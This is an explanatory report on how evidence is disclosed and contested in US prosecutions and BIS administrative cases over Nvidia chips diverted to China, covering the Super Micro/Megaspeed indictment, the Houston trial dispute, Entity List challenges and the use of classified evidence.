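The new indictment adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, to the Super Micro case, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). He faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Prosecutors say Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated the servers' shipment to China and used his own companies as a front. An Associated Press story, republished as Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), called this the administration's "most definitive allegation to date" about Megaspeed.

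The most damaging evidence is a set of messages. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes them in the most detail, though the site produces its stories with AI tools. After Super Micro stopped selling to Megaspeed, the broker Willy Sun told Wally Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder, that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

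If the text is genuine, it is strong evidence that Liaw meant to deceive his employer. It is weaker evidence of diversion, because a text about the buyer doesn't show where the servers went. This order also wouldn't explain the 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find when it checked Megaspeed's sites, because Megaspeed had imported those chips itself.

Other messages are weaker evidence. When Liaw sent Shao a screenshot of a newspaper article about Alice Huang and possible sales of banned chips, Shao replied with a sobbing emoji, but an honest business partner might also have found the article upsetting.

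Prosecutors also say that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If true, this makes the alleged scheme more alarming, but it doesn't show that anyone used the servers to design weapons.

The indictment partly helps Nvidia. If Liaw had to hide Megaspeed behind a Japanese company, the sellers' compliance staff may have been deceived. That defence is much weaker for sales made openly to Megaspeed. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law, according to Scribner. But Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export violations, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

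A jury may never hear much of this. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, but Shao and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, are fugitives. Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful", but prosecutors haven't charged it, so it has no trial in which to contest their claims. The indictment refers to a Megaspeed "Owner-1", and the only person to identify the owner as Alice Huang is an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters.

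### Why agencies hold evidence back

Officials often have good reasons for keeping evidence secret. Publishing it can endanger an informant in a Chinese company or alert people that their phones are tapped. In a pending case, secrecy rules stop prosecutors from disclosing what a grand jury has heard, and publicity can prompt suspects to destroy records or stay abroad. Secrecy can also protect diplomacy. Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025 and travelled there the following May, and a formal case against China's best-known AI company could have upset the talks. That might be why officials spoke about DeepSeek anonymously.

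When agencies keep their evidence secret, outsiders can't tell a strong case from a weak one. Agencies make this worse when they disclose evidence selectively. In the joint statement, the two departments said they "don't typically comment on ongoing investigations", then praised the "excellent work" of the Commerce Department under Lutnick. They gave the dates when they had acted, but left out Teter's emails and the reported pause.

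Officials could often release more detail without exposing a source. In the DeepSeek case, they could have named the exact Blackwell model and said roughly when the chips arrived.

### How Congress obtains records

Lawmakers usually begin with a preservation letter, which asks an agency or company not to destroy documents but doesn't require it to hand them over. Democrats sent two to the administration, on 11 and 12 November. Senator Tim Scott sent one to the Commerce Department in December and another to Nvidia, with a deadline of 10 December, as Williams and Cirrone (2026) reported in *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation*.

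The next step is to request particular documents, such as the list of "is informed" letters. The 2018 export control statute keeps companies' licensing information from the public but requires the government to give it to the relevant committees if the chair or the senior minority member asks.

Committees can also question witnesses. The two House committees interviewed Teter under oath and released the full transcript five days later (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript*, 2026). Getting officials to testify has been harder. Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee and then changed his mind, which Scott called "troubling and potentially telling". Scott summoned Kessler and said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to appear. According to Mollman's *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (2026), Lutnick is now due to testify on 17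 December.

If a witness refuses, a committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority normally controls that power. Mollman notes that Democrats take over both chambers within weeks, so the lawmakers who wrote the November letters may soon be able to subpoena what they requested. The administration could still claim executive privilege or refuse to open criminal files, and a court fight over either could take years.

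### Judging an accusation without a trial

A reader can judge a public accusation or denial by asking who made it, what record it is based on, and what could prove it wrong.

Named speakers risk their reputations if they are wrong, but they may still benefit from giving a particular answer. For example, an official in Kessler's own department told the press about his reported instruction to follow the rules strictly. An unnamed source may know more, but readers can't judge the source's motives or hold anyone responsible for a mistake.

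People are more careful under oath, when a lie could be a crime. In 2025, when he was not under oath, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Under oath in December 2026, he acknowledged reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to the Republican summary of his testimony. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further and said Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted". The transcript is now public, as reported in ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026), so readers can check both accounts against it.

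Sharpe Research checked 32 claims that lawmakers had made about Teter's interview against the transcript. The transcript contradicted none of them, but three of the claims did not appear in it.

The Blackwell allegation against DeepSeek is weak on all three questions. The official is unnamed and released no document, and the prediction that DeepSeek would hide the evidence means that finding none would not count against the allegation. A serial number from one of the chips would be a good start, because Nvidia could look up who bought that chip.

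## Contesting the evidence in court and before agencies

The people convicted in the best-known chip-smuggling cases pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the evidence against them. A defendant who goes to trial can demand government records, ask the judge to exclude evidence, and dispute whether the chips needed a licence. A company that BIS fines has fewer ways to contest the case, and a company on the Entity List may never see the evidence against it.

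### The White House papers in the Houston case

Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, the two businessmen charged in Operation Gatekeeper, have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reported. Their trial was due to start in Houston on 15 June 2026. In early June, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House material about Nvidia's sales to China. He had already indicated that failing to produce it would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

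On 8 December 2025, hours after the Justice Department announced the charges in the Houston case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to vetted customers in China. Many of the chips in the case were H200s. Lawyers for one of the two men argued that records of Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence.

The dates are a problem for this theory. Fox (2025), the Commerce Department agent who swore the complaint against Yuan, signed it ten days before Trump's announcement and alleged a conspiracy that began in November 2023. A later change of policy doesn't normally excuse an earlier violation. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court held that the government could prosecute people for breaking a regulation it had since revoked. Here the government hasn't revoked the rule. An exporter still needs a licence to send an H200 to China,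 and BIS would have been very unlikely to grant one for chips relabelled as SANDKYAN parts.

Unpublished papers are no better evidence of what the defendants believed, because Gong and Yuan can't have relied on discussions they never heard about. But if officials had privately concluded in mid-2025 that H200s posed little danger, the defence could have used the papers to challenge a government witness who told the jury otherwise, or to ask for a lighter sentence.

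Hoyt's order went further than the defence had asked. Prosecutors must normally hand over evidence favourable to the defence if it is held by the "prosecution team", meaning themselves and the investigators who work with them. The defence argued that Trump controlled the Justice Department so tightly that this duty extended to his own actions. Hoyt's reasoning would have applied to any president. He told prosecutors to examine "any and all statements published or unpublished" that might show a presidential policy affecting enforcement, even "tangentially". The department replied that the communications were privileged.

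On the evening of 15 June, Hoyt withdrew his demand for the White House records. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that the withdrawal took up one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial. He decided that prosecutors had met their obligations without the White House material. An employee in his chambers told Bloomberg Tax that the new trial date was undetermined. Because Hoyt withdrew the demand, no appeals court had to decide whether the White House can be part of a prosecution team, and defendants in other chip cases can raise the question again.

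Prosecutors will still have to deal with Trump's announcement in front of a jury. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, suggested calling a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify that the president's remarks didn't change the rules at the time. That would answer the legal point, but it would also let the defence ask the officer whether the government now approves sales of the same chip.

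Trump has created a similar difficulty for any future case against Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by saying that Huang had been "completely exonerated". Todd Blanche of the Justice Department then asked which investigation people meant. Wu argues in *Before We Close the NVIDIA Case, Did Anyone Open It?* (2026) that if prosecutors ever charged Huang, his lawyers would demand the findings behind Trump's remark. They probably would, but a president's opinion isn't evidence of what Huang knew, and a judge might well keep the remark from the jury.

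### Keeping evidence out

A judge can exclude evidence that the government obtained unlawfully, even if the evidence is reliable. EconoTimes reviewed five chip prosecutions and counted one decision excluding key evidence. It didn't name the case, the court or the legal ground, so we can't use the ruling to judge how strong any particular prosecution is.

FBI agents served a search warrant on Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets, and then questioned him for three hours in the back of an unmarked vehicle. According to MLex's *Judge suppresses statements made to FBI during interrogation of ex-Google engineer* (2025), the judge found that the agents had violated the Miranda rule, which requires police to warn a suspect in custody of the right to silence and to a lawyer. The judge excluded Ding's statements but let prosecutors use the contents of his phone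 and computers, because Ding had given up his passwords voluntarily.

A smuggling case could survive the same ruling fairly easily. In the ALX and Zheng cases, the damaging messages were written before anyone was arrested, and prosecutors can use them without any statement from the defendants. Excluding the phones would weaken the prosecution far more, because the messages on them are the best evidence that the defendants knew about the licence rules.

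A defendant can try to exclude evidence from a phone by challenging the warrant. In an Alaskan case, agents searched for evidence against Sergey Nefedov after he tried to export snow machines. Muse (2026), in *Closing Argument Following Franks Hearing on Motion to Suppress Evidence*, argued for the defence that the agents began investigating because they mistakenly believed he had violated the export regulations. Even if that is true, a mistake alone isn't enough. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the defence has to show that the agent who applied for the warrant made a false statement deliberately or recklessly, and that there was no probable cause without it.

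Such mistakes are easy to make in chip cases because the rules have changed so often. Suppose an agent swore in 2025 that a seller had broken the law by sending H100s to an ordinary Malaysian buyer without a licence. That sale needed no licence at the time. The defence could argue that the agent should have known this, but if the application also described messages about a customer in Shenzhen, the warrant would probably still be valid.

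### Disputing whether the chip was controlled

Charles (2026), a former prosecutor of export cases, begins *Nvidia Chips, China, and What Prosecutors Have to Prove* with what was shipped and which regulations applied at the time. This order makes sense because if the item needed no licence, the other questions don't matter.

Whether export controls cover an AI chip usually depends on its total processing performance, for which the main threshold is 4,800. Each score in the table is the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers multiplied by eight.

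| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | About half |
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 4 per cent above |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | More than three times |

The defence has little room to dispute that an H100 or H200 exceeds the performance threshold. The A100's score is only just over it, and the chip rarely reaches its peak speed in practice, but a laboratory test showing this wouldn't help the defence because the rule uses the theoretical maximum. Prosecutors can overstate a chip's score by relying on the manufacturer's advertised speed, which often assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data. That assumption doubles the figure, and the rule doesn't count the gain.

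Some chips below the 4,800 threshold still need a licence because they pack a lot of performance into a small area. For these chips, the requirement can depend on whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. The government can also start requiring a licence for an existing chip, as it did for the H20 in April 2025. A defendant who shipped H20s that spring would want to know exactly when the requirement took effect and whom it bound.

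Government witnesses can't decide for the jury whether an exported item was controlled. In *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu* (2013), a federal appeals court threw out two convictions over electronic parts sent to China. The trial judge had told jurors to accept the State Department's finding, made after the exports, that the parts were on the US munitions list. The appeals court held that the jury had to decide this for itself. It upheld other convictions in the case, including some for goods that the Commerce Department controls. Commerce controls AI chips under a separate list, but the same principle should apply. A BIS licensing officer can explain how the control threshold works, and the jury then decides whether the servers contained chips that exceeded it.

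Defendants have a better chance of winning this argument when the government doesn't have the goods. In Houston, an expert can examine the chips that agents seized. If servers have already reached China, prosecutors need invoices and serial numbers to show which chips they contained.

### Disputing willfulness

A defendant can admit shipping the goods and lying on the customs form but still deny willfully breaking the export rules. *United States v. Pulungan* (2009) is a precedent for this defence. Doni Pulungan tried to send riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence and concealed where they were going. He wrongly believed that the United States still had an embargo on Indonesia. The appeals court reversed his conviction because this belief didn't show that he knew the scopes needed a licence.

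The same argument could work for some chip brokers. A broker may hide a Chinese buyer because Nvidia's distributors refuse to supply Chinese customers, or because the buyer wants to avoid tax. Either motive would explain a false end-user form without proving that the broker knew about US export law. The argument does not help someone who wrote, as Kelly did in the Atlanta case, that China was "a banned country for distribution".

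The choice of charges can affect what prosecutors have to prove. The complaint against Yuan alleged a conspiracy to violate the export control statute, which requires proof of willfulness. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* against Gong instead alleged conspiracy and smuggling under the general criminal code. The smuggling law applies to anyone who "fraudulently or knowingly" exports goods contrary to US law. Judges have generally still wanted proof that the defendant knew the export was unlawful, so Gong may not be much worse off than Yuan, but his lawyers have more to dispute in the jury instructions.

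Prosecutors run a risk when they allege more than they need to, as Ding's case also shows. After his trial, the judge upheld his conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage, because the evidence didn't prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Prosecutors in chip cases don't have to prove any link to the Chinese government, and officials who publicly claim one, as an FBI official did in the Lui case, give the defence a claim that is easy to attack.

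Jurors can draw similar distinctions. In November 2026, after a trial of more than two months, a jury in Brooklyn found Huawei and three affiliates guilty on 10 of 12 counts (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The counts included bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, but none concerned AI chips. Jurors accepted that Huawei had deceived its banks about its business in Iran, but acquitted it of obstruction and of racketeering, the charge that it operated as a criminal enterprise. Huawei says it will appeal. The verdict is not evidence that SMIC made Huawei's chips unlawfully, but it shows that US prosecutors can take a large Chinese company to trial and win.

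### Classified evidence at a criminal trial

Some of the best evidence of where chips went is probably secret, such as an intercepted call or a report from an informant in a Chinese data centre. The government may want a conviction without revealing how it knows. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 gives judges a way to deal with this before the trial starts:

1. Prosecutors can ask the judge, without the defence present, for permission to remove classified details from the documents they must hand over, or to provide a summary.
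2. The defence must say in advance which classified information it expects to reveal.
3. The judge holds a hearing, usually closed, on whether that information is relevant and admissible.
4. Prosecutors can offer a summary, or admit the facts that the information would tend to prove. The judge accepts this if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
5. If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still refuses to disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the case, drop some of the charges, exclude a witness or decide the disputed point against the government.

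If an informant in Shenzhen photographed the serial numbers of the 60 servers from the hypothetical Texas sale, the photographs would be excellent proof of the destination. But the sales manager's lawyers would want to know who took them and whether that person was paid, and the government might choose not to use the photographs rather than answer. Prosecutors could then rely on the waybill and the repair log instead. They could also charge only conspiracy, which doesn't require proof that the servers arrived.

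Secret evidence is therefore often more useful for finding ordinary evidence than for persuading a jury. Agents may learn from an intercepted call which phone to seize, and that phone may contain all the evidence they need.

Evidence from national security surveillance is harder for the defence to challenge. In the Huawei case, prosecutors gave notice in 2019 that they intended to use material from secret surveillance. A defendant can ask the judge to exclude such material, but judges almost always review the government's surveillance applications in private, so defence lawyers have to challenge the applications without having read them.

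If the only evidence that DeepSeek has Blackwell chips came from a source the government won't expose, a prosecutor might be unable to bring a case.

### Fighting a BIS charge

Under Part 766, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rules for civil cases, a company that receives a charging letter must admit or deny each allegation separately in its answer. BIS can treat any allegation the company doesn't deny as admitted. The company normally loses any defence it leaves out of the answer, and it normally loses the right to a hearing if it doesn't request one there. All papers must be in English.

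If the Johor buyer from the earlier example contested the charges, it would deny that the 60 crates contained controlled servers, say they held ordinary spare parts, and demand a hearing. If it missed the 30-day deadline and lost by default, it would have a year to ask for the case to be reopened, and it would need a good reason and a full answer to the charges.

The buyer could then make BIS produce evidence. Each side can send the other written questions, request documents and apply to question witnesses under oath before the hearing. The judge can issue subpoenas if there is "substantial reason to believe" that the evidence wouldn't otherwise be available. BIS may rely on a sworn statement from the freight agent, but it has to supply the statement early enough for the buyer to object and insist on cross-examining the agent. If the agent lives in Hong Kong, a subpoena won't bring him to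 Washington, and the judge would have to decide how much weight to give a statement the buyer couldn't test by cross-examination.

BIS can protect its sources more easily in an administrative case than a prosecutor can in court. The judge may limit what the buyer sees and direct BIS to prepare an unclassified summary. The judge may then compare the summary with the original to check that it is accurate and omits only what is necessary. If a summary would be unfair, the judge can arrange for the buyer's lawyer to get a security clearance or to see the documents after promising to keep them secret.

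BIS borrows its administrative law judges from the US Coast Guard, so they don't work for the agency that brings the charges. But in ordinary export cases the judge only recommends a decision, which the under secretary who heads BIS can affirm, change or vacate. Even if the Johor buyer persuaded the judge that BIS had failed to prove what was in the crates, the under secretary could still rule against the buyer. BIS can also withdraw a charging letter at any time, which lets it abandon a weak case before a judge rules against it.

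After the final decision, the company can go to a federal court "as authorized by law", though the scope of the court's review is uncertain. Congress required BIS to hold formal hearings before imposing a civil penalty, but exempted most of what BIS does from the ordinary law on judicial review. BIS settles so many cases that courts have had little opportunity to decide how closely to examine the evidence in a contested one.

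Older rulings favour the government. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties for unlicensed exports without proving knowledge. A newer ruling gives companies some hope. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people are entitled to a jury trial when the securities regulator seeks civil penalties against them for fraud. An exporter facing a large fine could claim the same right. BIS would reply that Congress has always been able to let officials, rather than juries, decide questions of foreign trade. It has a good chance of winning, because the Supreme Court recognised such an exception in *Jarkesy* itself.

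### Getting off the Entity List

A foreign company on the Entity List gets no hearing, but it can write to the committee that listed it, explain why the listing is wrong or out of date, and attach evidence. The committee replies in writing. If it refuses the request, the company can't appeal within the Commerce Department, although it can apply again.

BIS publishes its reasons for a listing, but often in a sentence or two that covers several companies at once, which makes it hard for a company to rebut the case against it. If the Johor buyer read only that it had "diverted items subject to the EAR to China", it wouldn't know which servers BIS meant, or whether the information came from a freight agent, a rival or a disgruntled former employee. Even if it proved where its 60 servers were, BIS might have meant a different shipment.

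Companies that get off the Entity List often do so by changing their behaviour rather than disproving the original allegation. BIS added Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, to the list in February 2024 because governments had used its products for censorship and surveillance. It removed the company that October, after Sandvine had reorganised and begun to leave dozens of countries. The Johor buyer might similarly dismiss its manager, admit inspectors to every site and let them authenticate the servers, though if it was innocent, it would be paying for reforms it didn't need.

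Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code makes it hard for a company to contest BIS's evidence in court. A judge reviewing a federal agency's decision usually applies the Administrative Procedure Act and asks whether the agency had enough evidence and gave sensible reasons. Section 4821 exempts BIS's export control decisions from the parts of the act that provide for this review. A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but neither claim gives the judge much reason to examine the evidence.

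Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, challenged its place on the Entity List in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*. BIS had listed it in July 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company denied the allegation and argued that Congress hadn't authorised listings over human rights. In July 2022 the D.C. Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the listing. Because export control decisions are exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, Esquel had to show that the Commerce Department had violated a clear and mandatory limit on its power. The judges found that it was unlikely to do so, without having to decide whether there had been any forced labour.

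A company accused of diverting chips would have an even weaker case than Esquel. Esquel could reasonably argue that the statute didn't cover human rights, but nobody doubts that BIS can list a company for smuggling AI servers.

Companies with property or a presence in the United States have more constitutional protection. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its American wind farm projects on security grounds. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Ralls had property in Oregon, and courts have generally held that foreign companies without property or a presence in the country can't claim this protection. The Johor buyer and most of the front companies in chip cases probably have neither.

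### The Pentagon's separate list

Chinese companies have done better against the Defense Department, which keeps its own list of Chinese military companies, separate from BIS's and made under different laws. The department's list doesn't impose a licence requirement on exports, and has mainly affected investment, government contracts and reputation. Judges can review it under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the cases show what can happen when a court does look at the evidence.

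The US Defense Department listed Xiaomi, the phone maker, as a Chinese military company in January 2021, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department relied heavily on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a Chinese government award to its founder for his contribution to "socialism with Chinese characteristics". In March 2021 Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the ban. He pointed out that hundreds of other business people had received the award and that 5G and AI are ordinary technologies for an electronics company. He also doubted how urgent the threat was, since the department had barely used its power to list companies in two decades. The department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list two months later.

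The government won the later cases, partly because Congress had written a new law with a much broader definition of a military company. Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, in July 2025. That September he upheld the listing of DJI, the drone maker, because it had a government status that brought it benefits and its drones had substantial military uses. He rejected several of the department's other reasons, including its claim that the Chinese Communist Party owned or controlled the company. Hesai and DJI both appealed to the D.C. Circuit.

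The test in all three cases was whether the department had "substantial evidence", which can be less than what is needed to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Xiaomi therefore didn't have to prove that it had no military ties, and the Hesai and DJI rulings don't prove that those companies have such ties.

### Deference or disclosure

Leaving such decisions to officials is easiest to justify when they are predicting a risk. A judge has no special ability to tell whether a new company in Johor will divert its next 100 servers, and a court case takes time and could expose a source.

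The Xiaomi case is the best argument for letting courts review BIS's listings. The Defense Department told investors that the company was a threat, but when a judge asked why, the department's explanation relied largely on an award and an interest in 5G. If section 4821 had covered the department's list, Xiaomi might still be on it. There is no good reason to think BIS never makes a similar mistake, and its committee has less reason to be careful when it knows no court will check its facts.

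DJI's case suggests that the government has less to fear from judges than its lawyers sometimes claim. Friedman rejected several weak reasons for the listing but upheld it on the others. But the evidence in the Pentagon cases came largely from public documents, such as company reports and Chinese government announcements. A file on chip smuggling is more likely to contain intercepted messages and informants' reports, so disclosing it would do more harm.

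Courts already have a way to reduce that problem. When the State Department designates a foreign terrorist organisation, Congress lets the D.C. Circuit review the decision, and the judges can read the classified part of the file in private. In 2010 the court told the department to reconsider its designation of an Iranian opposition group because it hadn't first let the group respond to the unclassified evidence. The group stayed on the list in the meantime, so the ruling created no danger. A private review is a weaker check than a trial, since only the government's lawyers can explain the secret material and judges are reluctant to overrule the government, but it would still catch a listing based on little evidence.

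Without waiting for Congress, BIS could take the more modest step of having the committee give a listed company an unclassified summary of the secret evidence against it within, say, 90 days of the listing, when speed matters less. BIS's own judges can already order such summaries in civil cases. If the Johor buyer knew which shipment BIS was asking about, it could produce the servers if it had them. A real smuggler would also learn something about the investigation from the summary, and BIS would have to leave out any date or detail that pointed to an informant.

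The Houston dispute is a poor model for broader disclosure. Hoyt's first order would have disclosed presidential discussions that had little to do with whether Gong and Yuan shipped chips without a licence. Defendants have a much stronger claim to records about the goods, such as the file showing how BIS classified a chip, or the notes of an inspector who counted the servers and found none missing.
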